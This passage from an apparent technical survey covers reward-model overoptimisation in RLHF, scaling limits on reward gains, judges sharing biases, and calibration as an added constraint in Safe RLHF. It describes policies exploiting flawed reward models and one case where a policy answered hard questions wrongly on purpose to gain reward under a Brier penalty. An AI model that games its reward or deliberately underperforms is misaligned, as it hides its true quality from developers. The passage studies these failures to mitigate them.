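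### Choosing the optimisation pressure

All these methods except weight averaging rely on a score that can be wrong, and stronger optimisation makes the errors matter more. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting a "gold-standard" reward model play the part of human raters. It labelled the training comparisons, other reward models learned from its labels, and the researchers optimised policies against the learned models. The learned score kept rising, but beyond a certain point the gold score fell. For best-of-N, the gain in gold score followed the curve

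$$d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence.

A rare flaw in the reward does more harm when the highest-scoring response is selected from more samples. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are bad but receive the highest scores. With four samples, a bad response is selected only 4% of the time, so selection mostly improves the output. With 100 samples, this happens 63% of the time.

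Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO and similar methods also deteriorate as the policy moves further from the reference model.

More preference data allows stronger optimisation, but not by much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the true gain can't exceed

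$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence a developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt, and σ is the spread of true quality. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't be expected to help. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the logarithm by only about 0.7.

The researchers tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For three sizes of learned reward model, the peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$, although $\log M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest. They simulated the optimisation by selecting or reweighting existing responses, so the result still needs testing on trained policies.

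*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) shows why reward errors can be so damaging. If the reward model overrates a type of response by 3 points, ideal training multiplies the odds of that response by an extra factor of $e^{3\beta}$, which is about 20 at β = 1 and 400 at β = 2. Averaging several reward models reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share, so an ensemble trained on the same raters' choices would still reflect those raters' dislike of hedging.

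The researchers also show how to predict the best possible gain before training, using the same covariance formula that Shapira and colleagues applied to sycophancy. The formula needs only the reference model's responses and their scores. About a thousand responses per prompt were usually enough to estimate the gain in the reward itself, though strong optimization pressure required more. In principle, a developer could use the same responses to estimate how training on a helpfulness reward would change safety or the Brier score.

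Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared real methods with the theoretical limit and found that best-of-N came close to it, while PPO, GRPO and DPO achieved much less reward for the same KL divergence. Developers can therefore avoid some of what they lose by moving away from the reference model. However, best-of-N takes a lot of compute, since it needed almost 10,000 samples per answer to approach the limit at the highest divergence. The experiments tested models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on summarisation and safety.

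A stronger distance penalty or earlier stopping helps when true quality has passed its peak. To find that peak, developers need a measure independent of the reward they are optimising. They can't rely on a fixed KL value either, because the same divergence can affect models differently. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), policies trained without a reference model drifted steadily from their starting point. A 2.8-billion-parameter model badly overoptimised at a divergence that caused no immediate collapse in a smaller and a larger model. Well-tuned runs with a KL penalty stayed close to the reference model.

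Different qualities may also peak at different points. In the earlier 70/30 example, accuracy rose throughout training while calibration got worse from the first step, so no stopping point would have preserved both. Less pressure can even be harmful. In the earlier sycophancy example, agreement rose under weak pressure and fell under strong pressure.

### Judges with the same faults

Most of this evidence comes from using models to score other models' outputs. *BeaverTails* (Ji et al., 2023) used a cost model to show that Safe RLHF made Alpaca-7B less harmful. Chen and colleagues used two scoring models and GPT-5.1, and Takakura and colleagues used larger reward models than those they trained against. The gold standards in the overoptimisation studies are also reward models.

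Researchers can use a gold-standard reward model to detect when a policy has exploited the quirks of a smaller reward model, but not when it has exploited a fault that both models share. One such fault could be the bias against hedging that Fein and colleagues found in leading reward models. If the gold-standard model has that bias, its score will rise as the policy stops hedging, and the researchers will record an improvement. The tests that Hu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues used are less exposed to this problem because many of them have answer keys or rules that a program can check. However, researchers can learn little about ordinary conversation from those tests.

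These methods have also been tested on a narrow range of data. Safe RLHF, RACO's safety experiments, the projection method and Monteiro Paes and colleagues' safety task all use BeaverTails or the related PKU-SafeRLHF data, and Takakura and colleagues use Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A method that balances helpfulness and harmlessness well may not work for honesty or calibration, where raters often can't tell which response is better.

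### Calibration as a third objective

Research on calibration and safety has mostly developed separately. RLCR and DCPO balance calibration against correctness but leave out safety. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) notes that neither Safe RLHF nor Constitutional AI includes calibration as a training signal. Hu and colleagues measured correctness, calibration and safety, but their merged models became better calibrated and less safe.

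A developer could add calibration to Safe RLHF as a second limit. The Brier score would suit this better than ECE, because it is an average of scores for single answers, just as the average cost is. The policy would then maximise

$$r-\lambda\,(c-d)-\mu\,\big((q-z)^2-b\big),$$

where $q$ is the stated confidence, $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $b$ is the highest acceptable Brier score and μ is a second multiplier.

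Without a ceiling, the multiplier μ can rise above 1. If a right answer earns one point, the policy can then get more reward by deliberately answering hard questions wrongly, as it did under the doubled Brier penalty described earlier. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts a ceiling on the multiplier in safety training, and a ceiling of 1 on μ would remove this incentive. The policy might then fail to meet the limit, but the developer would at least learn that the limit was too strict for what the model knows.

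The limit would also apply only on average. An agent could meet it with excellent calibration on easy questions while remaining overconfident on hard ones, much as the mix of A and C met the safety limit with mostly unsafe responses. Separate limits for easy and hard questions would help, but only for questions whose answers the developer can check.
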